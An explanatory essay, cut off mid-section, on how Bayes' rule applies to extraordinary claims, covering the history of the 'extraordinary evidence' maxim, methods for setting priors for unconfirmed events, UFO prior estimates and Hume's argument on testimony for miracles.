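# Extraordinary claims, base rates and accumulating case reports

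## What makes a claim extraordinary, and how does evidence change its odds?

An extraordinary claim is one that looks very unlikely before anyone weighs the specific evidence for it. Examples include the claims that alien craft visit the Earth, that some people can read minds, and that an animal zoologists count as extinct survives in a remote forest. A less dramatic example is the claim that a common drug causes a rare injury through a mechanism no pharmacologist has described. People who believe such claims can usually point to case reports, which are accounts of single events offered as instances of the claim outside any planned study. A friend's story that he ate garlic and woke the next morning without his cold is a case report. Such reports can accumulate for decades without a single confirmed case, and it is hard to say how much they should change anyone's belief in the claim.

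### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a rule for how evidence changes the odds of a claim, and it needs only multiplication. Suppose that it rains in a certain town on 3 of the 30 days in June. A base rate is how often something is true or happens in a relevant group of cases, so the base rate of rain on June days there is one in ten. Someone at work there in a windowless office can use that figure as a prior, which is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here that is 1/10 divided by 9/10, or 1/9, so the odds of rain are 1 to 9.

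Now a colleague comes in with an umbrella. Suppose he brings it on 80% of wet days and, being cautious, on 20% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false, which here is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two numbers:

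posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of the claim after the person accounts for that evidence. Odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 4, become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31%. A dry day is still more likely, even though the umbrella is good evidence of rain.

The same calculation shows why the garlic story is weak evidence. Colds clear up by themselves, so some people would wake up better after eating garlic even if it did nothing. The background rate is how often such reports arise when the claim is false, whether through error, invention or coincidence, and it is the denominator of the likelihood ratio for any case report. If one in five sufferers recovers overnight anyway, and garlic would raise that to one in four, the friend's recovery has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, even if the friend is completely honest.

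An invented example shows the effect of evidence on a claim with longer odds. A harbour authority cut off the power to a disused lighthouse years ago but left the lamp in place, and the claim is that the lamp sometimes lights by itself with no source of power. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, and a walker then reports that she saw the lamp shining on Tuesday night. Moonlight on the glass, boys with torches and tall stories can also produce such reports, so suppose a report like hers had a 50% chance of turning up this year if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, and multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives 1 to 100,000. Her report has made the claim about ten times as probable, but the claim is still almost certainly false.

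People reason this way without doing the arithmetic. The physician Steven Novella, in *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), imagined a driver who comes home with a dented fender, a little blood and some brown hair on it, and tells their spouse that the car hit a deer. Most spouses would accept that, and so would the insurance company. If the driver said the car hit a bigfoot, they would want more evidence than the same dent, blood and hair.

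### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

In these terms, a claim is extraordinary when its prior is very low, which is different from sounding strange. In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, the astrobiologist Sean McMahon notes that you inhale a few molecules of Julius Caesar's dying breath every minute. This sounds absurd, but a breath holds about ten thousand billion billion molecules and the atmosphere holds about that many breaths, so each lungful should contain roughly one molecule from Caesar's. McMahon offers this as an extraordinary claim that ordinary evidence can establish, but it is better described as a claim that was never improbable to anyone who knew those two numbers.

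The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, a founder and critic of the modern sceptics' movement, thought scientists often mistook the bizarre for the extraordinary. In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), he wrote that many of them found telepathy more reasonable than Sasquatch because monsters seem bizarre. Yet a new ape would be a modest surprise for zoology, while telepathy would upend much of psychology. A claim is extraordinary to the extent that it conflicts with established knowledge, so how extraordinary it is depends on who is judging it and what they know. Secular Frontier's blog post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, which defends the same Bayesian reading, gives the example of a healing by the Virgin Mary, a far more extraordinary claim to a naturalist than to a Catholic.

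Extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. The numerator is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of a million requires evidence that would appear at most once in a million times if the claim were false. At the lighthouse, where the background rate is 5%, the ratio could not exceed 20 even if the claim made a report certain. A vivid story from a shaken witness would not raise that limit, but an undramatic meter reading might.

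In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1814) imagined one urn holding a million balls, one white and the rest black, and another holding a million numbers. Drawing the white ball strikes us as extraordinary. Drawing the number 475,813 is exactly as improbable, but it does not seem extraordinary because nobody had set that number apart from the others.

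If a witness who reports draws correctly 99 times in 100 says the ball was white, the likelihood ratio is 99% over 1%, or 99, and the odds rise from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. If she says the number was 475,813, the ratio is about 99 million, because a mistaken witness could name any of 999,999 wrong numbers and would name that one only about once in a hundred million draws. The odds rise to 99 to 1 in favour. A casual remark about a lottery number is therefore extraordinary evidence, at least when the witness has no reason to favour that number, as she might if she held the ticket.

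### Where the maxim comes from

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is usually credited to Carl Sagan, but the idea is much older. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021), published on Quote Investigator, a website on the origins of sayings, lists dated versions starting in 1708 with Benjamin Bayly, who wrote of matters that "will require a very extraordinary proof". In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and argued that testimony loses force as the fact it reports becomes more unusual. Laplace's version, that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs, was in print in French by 1810 according to O'Toole, a few years before the essay usually cited for it.

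After that, people on every side used the principle. The historian of scepticism Daniel Loxton collected examples in Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012). In 1824 a clergyman used it against the Quakers, whose prophetesses worked no miracles. In 1906 Joseph Rinn, a friend of Houdini, used it against spirit mediums. The exact sentence "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" appears in a 1911 book defending spirit photography, and its writer believed he was supplying that evidence.

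The modern slogan dates from the 1970s. In a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review*, Truzzi wrote "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof", and compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found no use by Sagan before the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977, which has "evidence" where Truzzi had "proof". Sagan's book *Broca's Brain* brought the slogan to a wide public in 1979. Loxton mistakenly dates the book to 1974, which would put Sagan first. On the record so far, Truzzi used the slogan two years before Sagan, though either man may have said it earlier. Mullins suspects that one picked it up from the other, since both had ties to Cornell University. Truzzi said that he had derived the phrase from Hume and Laplace, and that Sagan had popularised it into "almost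 the war cry of some scoffers".

### Can a sceptic demand any amount of evidence?

That last remark points to the main complaint about the maxim, that critics can keep raising the standard of proof. In his 1978 article, Truzzi described the usual argument. Parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy by experiment, say that their controls are stricter than those in most of experimental psychology. The critic replies that they should be, because the claim is more extraordinary. When the controls get stricter still, the critic suggests that the experimenter may have cheated, and the parapsychologist concludes that nothing would ever be enough. Truzzi blamed the claimants for thin evidence and the critics for never saying what would change their minds.

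A reader who wrote to Novella worried that if aliens really did make half-hidden visits to Earth, we might never find out, because sceptics could set the standard of evidence by gut feeling. Worse, they could lower the prior after seeing the evidence, just enough to dismiss it.

The geologist David Deming (2016) objects in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so anyone can apply the word to an idea they dislike. His example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cold spell. Its proponents had physical evidence, including glass spherules and a layer rich in iridium, but critics still called it an extraordinary claim.

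The answer to all three is to state the prior in advance. Anyone who puts the odds of the lighthouse claim at 1 to 1,000,000 has also said how much evidence would change their mind. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of a million brings the claim to even odds, and a ratio of 99 million brings it to a probability of 99%. That is a large requirement, but it is finite and both sides can see it. If the evidence arrives and the sceptic then says the prior was really 1 to a trillion, everyone can see that the requirement has changed and ask what new reason justifies the change.

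A sceptic can instead keep the same prior and give each piece of evidence less weight. Suspicion of fraud works this way. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that an experimenter would fake a given result cannot give that result a likelihood ratio above 1,000, however good the controls. That judgement can be fair, but the sceptic also has to state the probability beforehand and say what would lower it, such as the same result from a laboratory with nothing to gain. Truzzi wanted the two sides to agree on such criteria before they argued about results.

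Not everyone will start from the same prior. Secular Frontier suggests that each side list the background beliefs behind its prior, which at least shows where they disagree. Novella concedes that taking priors into account means missing some true discoveries, but he thinks the alternative is to let one small new result outweigh everything already known.

Deming instead proposes counting observations. On his reading of Hume, if people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish that lead can float. This also specifies how much evidence is needed, but it gives every observation equal weight. A hundred thousand people might have watched the same conjuring trick. One piece of lead that floated for a month in an open laboratory, where any physicist could examine it, would be stronger evidence than all their reports, because it would be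 much harder to explain if lead could not float.

A claim that falls short of the required evidence is unproved, not refuted, as Truzzi insisted in *Zetetic Ruminations on Skepticism and Anomalies in Science* (1987). The arithmetic supports him, since the walker's report improved the odds of the lighthouse claim, though only to a very poor 1 to 100,000.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about such reports often go wrong because people confuse three questions. The first is whether the reported event happened, such as a light shining from the tower on Tuesday. The second is whether it had an ordinary cause, such as a reflection or a trespasser with a torch. The third is whether one specific extraordinary cause, such as a lamp that lights without power, produced it.

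For this reason, Truzzi separated the event from its explanation. He thought investigators should first ask whether anything out of the ordinary happened, then look for an ordinary explanation, and turn to extraordinary ones only if the ordinary ones fail. Even then, an explanation should not be favored because its supporters are the most vocal. "Falsifying certain explanations does not automatically validate another explanation", he wrote. If a guessing experiment produced high scores, and chance and every ordinary cause were ruled out, telepathy would still be competing with psychokinesis (the movement of objects by thought) and even demonic possession.

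Suppose someone who has heard the walker's report thinks there is an even chance that a light really shone. If it did, they put the chance that it had no ordinary cause at 1 in 5,000. If it had no ordinary cause, they put the chance that the lamp lit without power, rather than through some other unheard-of process, at 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, the same probability the claim had after her report. This person can believe the walker may well be right about what she saw and still be almost certain that the lamp did not light itself. A report from a second honest walker would raise the first probability but might not change the other two.

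## How is a prior set for something that has never been confirmed?

The office worker who wonders about rain can count the wet days in past Junes, but the odds of 1 to 1,000,000 for the lighthouse claim can't come from a count of confirmed cases, because nobody has ever confirmed that a lamp lit itself without power. People who need a prior for such a claim mostly use one of four methods. They count the failures so far, borrow a rate from similar cases, multiply the chances of the steps the claim would need, or ask how much evidence it would take to make them unsure. The results can differ by factors of a million, so it matters what each method leaves out.

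### Counting failures

Suppose a camera has watched the lamp for 1,000 nights and the lamp has never lit. The observed frequency of lighting is zero, but that doesn't prove the lamp will stay dark on the next night. Laplace's rule of succession gives a small positive probability instead. After S successes in n trials, it puts the probability of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) when there have been no successes. For the lamp, that is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%.

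Laplace derived the formula by assuming that, before the first trial, every rate of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This assumption, called a uniform prior, has the effect of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The philosopher of science John Norton recounts how Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and expressed the result as a bet, at odds of about 1.8 million to 1, that the sun would rise again. Laplace added that the odds are far higher for anyone who knows why it rises. The formula doesn't take knowledge of causes into account, and that is most of what people know about lamps.

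A second formula comes from the prior of the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on rates very close to 0 or 1. After n failures, the formula gives a chance of success on the next trial of 0.5/(n + 1), so the lamp's chance on the next night drops to about 1 in 2,000.

Doctors more often use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet occurred. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5%, the point at which a clean record becomes surprising, and solving for a small p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster in the operating theatre, provided they have data on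 more than 30 patients.

| Rule | Formula after n failures | Result for n = 1,000 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 0.1% | chance of success on the next trial |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.05% | chance of success on the next trial |
| Rule of three | 3/n | 0.3% | 95% upper bound on the rate |

The rule of three gives an upper limit, so it causes trouble when people use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives, and the disorder affects roughly one newborn in 250,000. Her chance of having it depended on how often the test gave a false positive, and nobody had yet seen one.

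The rule of three allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3 in 13,000. At that upper limit, the child would have about a 2% chance of having the disorder. The three statisticians instead consulted medical experts, estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, and arrived at about 5%. Using the upper limit made the danger to the child look smaller, even though it seemed cautious. Likewise, overstating the background rate for case reports makes the evidence look weaker than it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when a calculation combines several such upper limits.

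The choice of prior matters more here than in most statistics. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only two of the common "uninformative" priors, including the uniform one, lead to 3/n. For the lamp, Jeffreys' prior gives an upper bound of about 0.19%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. With only ten failures, Winkler and colleagues could get an upper bound anywhere from almost zero to 24% by choosing among priors that are all supposed to express ignorance. The uniform prior also puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a serious drug reaction. As *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, it treats a rate between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed.

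### What counts as a trial?

Suppose the question is now whether the lamp, which has stayed dark for 1,000 nights, will light at least once in the next 1,000. Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how those past nights are divided into trials. Treating them as a single failed trial gives 1/3. Dividing them into ten trials of 100 nights and applying the rule ten times in a row gives 10/21, or 48%. Counting each night as a trial gives 1,000/2,001, just under 50%.

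The two estimates differ because they start from different priors. A uniform prior on one 1,000-night trial gives the lamp an even chance of lighting during it. A uniform prior on single nights gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the lamp lighting at least once in 1,000 nights. Nobody who finds the claim extraordinary would start with either prior. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the probability of unprecedented events to its 50% starting probability, and suggests taking a lower one from reference classes or common sense.

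Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed the dependence on the unit of time. They treat time as continuous, assume the event happens at some unknown average rate, and look for a prior on that rate that stays the same whether the rate is measured per night or per hour. Only one kind of prior does. It gives equal weight to every power of ten, so a rate between one in 100 and one in 10 is as likely as one between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

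This prior has a defect when there are no successes to count, because the calculation then gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen. Sevilla and Erdil get round this by dividing the observed time into ever shorter trials and seeing where Laplace's rule ends up. If nothing has happened for a time T, the probability that nothing happens for a further time t is

1/(1 + t/T)

For the lamp, T is 1,000 nights. The chance that it lights is 1 in 1,001 on the next night and one half over the next 1,000 nights, whatever unit of time is used.

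Sevilla and Erdil's fix adds one imaginary success, which makes very low rates artificially unlikely. They warn that it is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, or when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. After 1,000 dark nights, the lamp would have a 99% chance of lighting at some time in the next 99,000 nights, about 270 years. The choice of prior matters less as events accumulate. For Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, the last three give a 38% chance of no further one before 2030 under their prior and 24% under Laplace's. Using the last fourteen, back to 1906, gives 44% and 40%.

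Both formulas also assume that the event is possible. They estimate how often a self-lighting lamp would light, whereas the lighthouse claim is that such a lamp exists. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their reasoning does not determine how likely an event is to be possible at all.

A record with no confirmed cases can still count against a claim, but only to the extent that we would expect confirmed cases if the claim were true. Suppose a lamp is said to light itself about once in ten years. Even if that were true, it would stay dark through 1,000 nights of filming about 76% of the time, so 1,000 dark nights would barely change the odds, from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:1,300,000. If the lamp is said to light once a month, 1,000 dark nights would practically rule the claim out. A believer who says that the lamp lights very rarely makes the claim harder to test by filming, but also makes any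 particular night's report less likely to be true.

### Borrowing a rate from similar cases

Winkler and colleagues use contrast agents, which make organs show up on a scan, to show what outside information can add. Radiologists know that an old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new agent has been given to 167 patients without a reaction. Based on those patients alone, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate.

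A doctor who expects the two agents to be similar can start from the old agent's rate of 0.15%, while being 95% sure that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 real patients, none of whom had a reaction, makes it 0.042 in 195, which gives an estimated risk of 0.02% and an upper bound of 0.11%. That is a big drop for so little data, since even at the old agent's rate, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions nearly four times in five. Most of the drop comes from the shape of the prior, which concentrates its weight very near zero.

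The old agent serves as a reference class, a group of cases from which someone takes a base rate. This choice is easy to defend because the two substances do the same job in similar patients. Choosing a reference class for an extraordinary claim is much harder. Any case belongs to many groups with different base rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

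The lighthouse lamp shows how bad this can get. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer looks for cases like it:

- There are 98 other disused lighthouses with their lamps still in place, and none has lit itself. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 100.
- Inventors have submitted 998 machines that they said would run without power, and none passed a test. The rule gives 1 in 1,000.
- About a billion ordinary lamps have sat disconnected in attics and warehouses, and none has lit itself. The rule gives 1 in a billion.

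There is some argument for each class, but the priors differ by a factor of ten million. None of the classes contains a confirmed case, so the rule gives a prior of one divided by the size of the class. The lighthouses look most like the case in question, but they give the highest prior only because there are so few of them. To get odds of 1 to 1,000,000 this way, the engineer would need a class of 999,999 failures.

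Knowledge of causes helps in choosing a reference class. As far as anyone knows, a lamp lights because current flows through it, whether it stands in a tower or an attic, so the billion lamps are relevant and the small lighthouse class is needlessly narrow. A believer can answer that the claim is that this lamp is different, and can point to radium, which glowed for years with no apparent source of power. That suggests another class, claimed effects that physics once could not accommodate. It has confirmed members, but people remember those and forget the many that came to nothing, so nobody knows its base rate.

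UFO reports raise the same dispute. The economist Robin Hanson concluded that secret groups on Earth or beyond it probably account for at least some of the most dramatic sightings. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, asked why those sightings deserve more credence than reports of witches, ghosts and Bigfoot, most of which people explain as misperception. Hanson had already said that he had looked at the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies and found it much worse. If he is right, that is a reason to assign the UFO reports a higher likelihood ratio. But the finding doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the prior, because the reference class has to be chosen before anyone judges the quality of these particular reports.

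### Multiplying the steps

Hanson did have a separate argument for the prior. In June 2021, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he broke the idea that aliens visit Earth into a chain of events. The probability that every event in a chain happens is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. His chain starts from panspermia, the hypothesis that life can travel between planets on rocks, and has four links:

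1. Rocks carrying simple life seeded the Earth when the Sun was still in the cluster of stars where it formed.
2. A planet around one of the Sun's sibling stars produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long before now.
3. That civilisation stops itself from expanding, wants to stop its siblings from expanding too, and long ago travelled here to wait.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows the kind of encounter that UFO witnesses describe.

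Hanson gave each link a probability of at least 10%, assuming the earlier links hold. Multiplying four probabilities of 10% gives 1 in 10,000. He called this a minimum because he thought most of the probabilities were probably higher.

He also argued that such a prior is not small by courtroom standards. The chance that a given person tries to kill another given person in a given hour is below one in a trillion, yet juries convict on testimony. But that chance is low mainly because there are so many people and hours, and a mistaken witness could have named any of them. An accusation that names one person and one hour is therefore strong evidence, like the report of number 475,813 from Laplace's urn. A mistaken sky-watcher has far fewer stories to choose from, and alien spacecraft are a popular choice, so a report of alien spacecraft is weaker evidence.

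The total depends on how Hanson divided the chain. His third link contains three separate conditions: the civilisation restrains itself, it wants to restrain others, and it comes here to do so. Giving each of those 10% would lower the total to 1 in a million, and splitting the last link would lower it further. Merging the first two links and giving the combined link 10% would instead raise the original total to 1 in 1,000. This is the unit problem again, because people tend to write "10%" for any step that seems unlikely but possible, however much the step contains. The total could also be too low because a chain follows only one route to the outcome. The possibility of aliens from another galaxy, with no connection to the Sun's siblings, would add to it.

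Readers mostly attacked the fourth link, because they could not think of a goal that would lead visitors to be evasive rather than hide completely or announce themselves. Hanson replied that human societies fight ruinous wars and stop having children, and that if we struggle to explain ourselves, we should not be confident about predicting "detailed behaviors of a completely alien civilization". One reader responded that if we have no idea what aliens want, any specific plan is one of an enormous number of possibilities and should get a very low probability, not the 50% that ignorance would suggest if there were only two options.

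The fourth link is a kind of behaviour that many motives could lead to. The reader's argument would be decisive if the link were a single motive, but its probability depends on the share of possible motives that would produce half-hidden visits. Nobody can count those motives, but the share is likely to be larger than the share for any one motive and smaller than it looks to someone who has just thought of a plausible story. The figure of 10% is a guess, and 1% or 0.1% would be about as easy to defend.

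In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding (2023) tried to supply the missing motive. A civilisation might want to watch how life develops elsewhere, perhaps to predict other civilisations it will one day meet, and a careful observer avoids disturbing what it studies. He gave a 10% probability that at least one advanced civilisation exists that could have reached us by now, and a 10% probability that it is here if it exists. He checked the second figure by asking whether humans would keep probes around a planet with life on it if they could. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a prior of about 1%.

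Vinding then accounts for the absence of clear evidence. He thinks there is a 10% chance that visitors would leave no trace, a 30% chance that people would see them occasionally, and a 60% chance that their presence would be obvious. If nobody has seen anything truly unusual, his 1% prior falls to about 0.1%. Because that 1% covers silent visitors as well as visible ones, only 30% of it, or 0.3%, is comparable with Hanson's figure. This is thirty times Hanson's minimum. Vinding says that a prior a few powers of ten lower than his would also be defensible.

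Anders Sandberg's *How to calculate the odds that an alien spaceship has been spotted* puts the prior at one in a billion. He thinks intelligent life is extremely rare per planet and would probably spread on a cosmic scale if it existed, so the fact that nobody has already paved over the Earth is evidence against it. This is his main disagreement with Hanson and Vinding. Hanson's argument requires a civilisation that can cross between stars but chooses not to expand, and Vinding thinks quiet civilisations might be common enough that an empty-looking sky is little evidence against them. Sandberg thinks neither is likely.

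The gap between Vinding's 1% prior that aliens are around and Sandberg's one in a billion matters more than most evidence could. Vinding estimated that occasional sightings of truly unusual objects would be 20 times as probable with aliens around as without them. That likelihood ratio would raise his prior to about 17%, but Sandberg's to only one in 50 million.

### Working back from imagined evidence

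The British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1950 that people could measure their own priors by running Bayes' rule in reverse. People have a reliable feeling for the odds of a claim only when those odds are near even. In Good's method, known as the device of imaginary results, a person therefore imagines evidence piling up until the claim seems about as likely to be true as false, then works out what prior would have led to that judgment. The physicist E. T. Jaynes took up the idea in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his probability textbook.

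Jaynes estimated his own prior for extrasensory perception by imagining a Mr Smith who says he can always tell which number from one to ten someone has written down. Smith will be right every time if he has the power, and one time in ten if he is guessing, so each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 10. Jaynes would think Smith lucky after one or two correct answers and would still not believe him after four. He thought he would begin to take the idea seriously after around ten. Ten correct answers multiply the odds by 10 billion, so if they bring Jaynes to about even odds, his prior odds must have been about 1 to 10 billion.

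Jaynes expressed this in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0, every factor of ten is worth 10, and his prior was −100. He said that someone might talk him into changing it by 10 decibels either way, or perhaps 30. The lighthouse claim starts at −60 decibels, so someone who holds that prior should feel unsure after the equivalent of six correct answers from Mr Smith. Anyone who would still dismiss the claim after eight has a lower prior than they said.

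The device measures a belief but does not justify it. Two people can use it honestly and get answers that differ by a factor of a million, and neither answer is evidence about telepathy. It also works only if the imagined test leaves just two possibilities. Jaynes admitted that in real life even 1,000 correct answers would not convince him, because he would suspect a trick first. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* he nevertheless kept the figure of −100 decibels, arguing that learning about other possible explanations does not change how strongly he believes in this one. He asked readers to try the device on other claims, including that dinosaurs still live in remote places and that seat belts do more harm than good.

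### Why the prior should not be zero

Some sceptics consider telepathy impossible, which means giving it a prior of zero in Bayes' rule. No number of correct answers could then persuade them, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Jaynes wrote that "to say zero is too dogmatic", since it means deciding in advance that no evidence could matter. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the warning against such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley made an exception for matters of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

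Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, argued that scientists do not behave as if their priors were zero. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay, yet physicists spend years and a great deal of money looking for it. If the lack of observations justified a probability of zero, their search would be a waste.

Earman found the same point in the work of Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay after Bayes died. In 1768 Price replied to Hume with the example of a solid of unknown make that has landed on the same face in a million throws. Price wrote that we can expect the same face again, but we can't be certain about the next throw, and we have still less reason to think that the solid will never show another face.

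A prior above zero can still be absurdly small. A prior of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is technically not dogmatic, but Mr Smith would need 100 correct answers in a row to bring someone who holds it to even odds, and that person should be able to say what they know that justifies requiring so many. Similarly, anyone who chooses 1 in 100 should expect about one in every hundred claims of the same sort to be true.

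### Giving a range

Because the methods disagree so widely, it is often more honest to give a range of powers of ten, such as "between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³", than a single number. For some quantities, a range is the only option. Lacki (2016) took the number of rocky planets whose past we could in principle observe to be roughly 10²¹, a figure known to within about a factor of ten. He wrote that the chance of intelligence arising on any one of them could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or smaller, and that there is no well-founded estimate of it.

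If one factor in a product is fairly well known and another could be almost anything, the product could be almost anything too. Sandberg, writing about his paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, put the uncertainty about how often life and intelligence emerge at 100 powers of ten or more, compared with seven for how long civilisations last. As a result, finding no sign of other civilisations lowers the estimate of how often life emerges far more than the estimate of how long civilisations last.

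For small probabilities, a likelihood ratio multiplies both ends of the range by about the same factor. The walker's report from the lighthouse, with a ratio of 10, would turn a range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ into 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Two people who start at opposite ends can therefore agree on how strongly her report supports the claim.

Reducing the range to one number needs care because the average of widely differing probabilities depends mostly on the highest. An engineer who thought the three classes of lamp and machine were equally likely to be the right one would have an overall prior of about 1 in 270. The 98 lighthouses alone contribute a third of 1 in 100, or 1 in 300, and the billion lamps make almost no difference. To keep an overall prior of 1 in 1,000,000, the engineer would have to give the lighthouse class a weight of less than 1 in 10,000. A sceptic who says "one in a million, but I could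 be wrong by a factor of a thousand" has probably not noticed how much of the prior comes from the chance of being wrong.

### Forecasts with no precedent

The same difficulty affects predictions of events that have never happened. Thorstad argues that members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do good by calculation, make extraordinary claims on thin evidence. One is that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or permanent collapse, for which many of them consider AI the most likely cause. He thinks they need to show more than that such an outcome is possible or that a few considerations point towards it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known proponents of high estimates, rejects the demand that people defer to majority opinion when their own reasoning seems sound. His example is his confident view, formed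 from economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan was costing the country trillions of dollars. Thorstad replies that growth did not clearly change when the bank changed course, and that even the economist Yudkowsky relied on thought "trillions" excessive. This weakens the example more than the principle, since a majority's prior can also be badly founded. Humanity's survival so far does not settle the matter either, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. The prior also depends on the choice of reference class, and either choice needs justification, since past technologies that people feared would end the world have all failed to do so, while many species have died out after a more capable one arrived.

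## How much should one report move the odds, and how much should several?

For most extraordinary claims, the evidence used to update the prior is testimony from people who say they saw the thing happen. The best-known rule for weighing it is the maxim in Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". If a man told Hume that a dead person had come back to life, Hume would ask which was less likely, that the man was lying or mistaken, or that the dead person had risen, and would reject the less likely one.

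### What the maxim compares

Hume used no formulas, and his readers have disagreed since at least the 1830s about which two probabilities he meant to compare. Earman sets out three candidates:

- Earman's own reading compares the chance that the event happened, given that the witness has reported it, with the chance that it did not. This makes the maxim true but almost empty, because it only tells us to believe a report that is more likely true than false when we have weighed everything.
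- The philosophers Gillies and Sobel compare the prior probability of the event with the probability that it does not happen and the witness reports it anyway.
- Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, suggested comparing the prior with how often the witness would report the event if it had not happened.

The second and third readings give a test that someone could apply before deciding what to believe, but both leave out how often the witness would report a real event. Suppose a warehouse has a trespasser on 4% of nights. The watchman notices half of them, and on 3% of the quiet nights he mistakes a cat or a shadow for one. In 10,000 nights there will be 400 trespassers, and he will report 200 of them and make 288 false reports. Any given report is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even though trespassers are more common than false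 reports.

Earman closes this gap by taking a witness who is almost certain to report a real miracle, as a devout believer would be. He sets the prior at 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is then about 1/q, where q is the chance that the witness reports a miracle when none has happened, and the posterior odds are

1/100,000,000 × 1/q

These odds favor the miracle only if q, the probability that the witness would wrongly report it, is below 1 in 100 million. If q is 1 in 10,000, the odds after the report are still 1 to 10,000. Earman thinks a follower of Hume can fairly say that no believer's error rate is nearly low enough, since believers can deceive themselves, fall for other people's tricks, or lie to win converts. He adds that probability theory does not prove this. The theory is a way to combine the probabilities, and someone still has to supply q.

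Peter Millican, a Hume scholar, defends a fourth reading in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*. Because Hume wrote of testimony "of such a kind", Millican takes him to compare the prior probability of the event, m, with the rate of falsehood, f, typical of that kind of testimony whatever it reports. If a witness makes mistakes at the rate f about everything, a true report of the event has probability m(1 − f) and a false one has probability (1 − m)f. The first is larger exactly when m is greater than f, which is Hume's maxim.

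The maxim works perfectly for some medical tests. Suppose one person in a million has a genetic condition, and the test for it gives the wrong answer one time in 1,000, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took the test, 999 would correctly test positive and 999,999 would falsely test positive, so someone who tests positive has only 1 chance in 1,002 of having the condition. Most people guess far higher because they consider the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists now call this mistake the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with anticipating its discovery by more than two centuries.

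### The lottery objection

Richard Price pointed out that the maxim does not hold for newspaper reports. If a paper says that ticket 11,423 won the lottery, we believe it, and we would believe it just as readily if the organisers had sold ten times as many tickets, making that result a tenth as probable.

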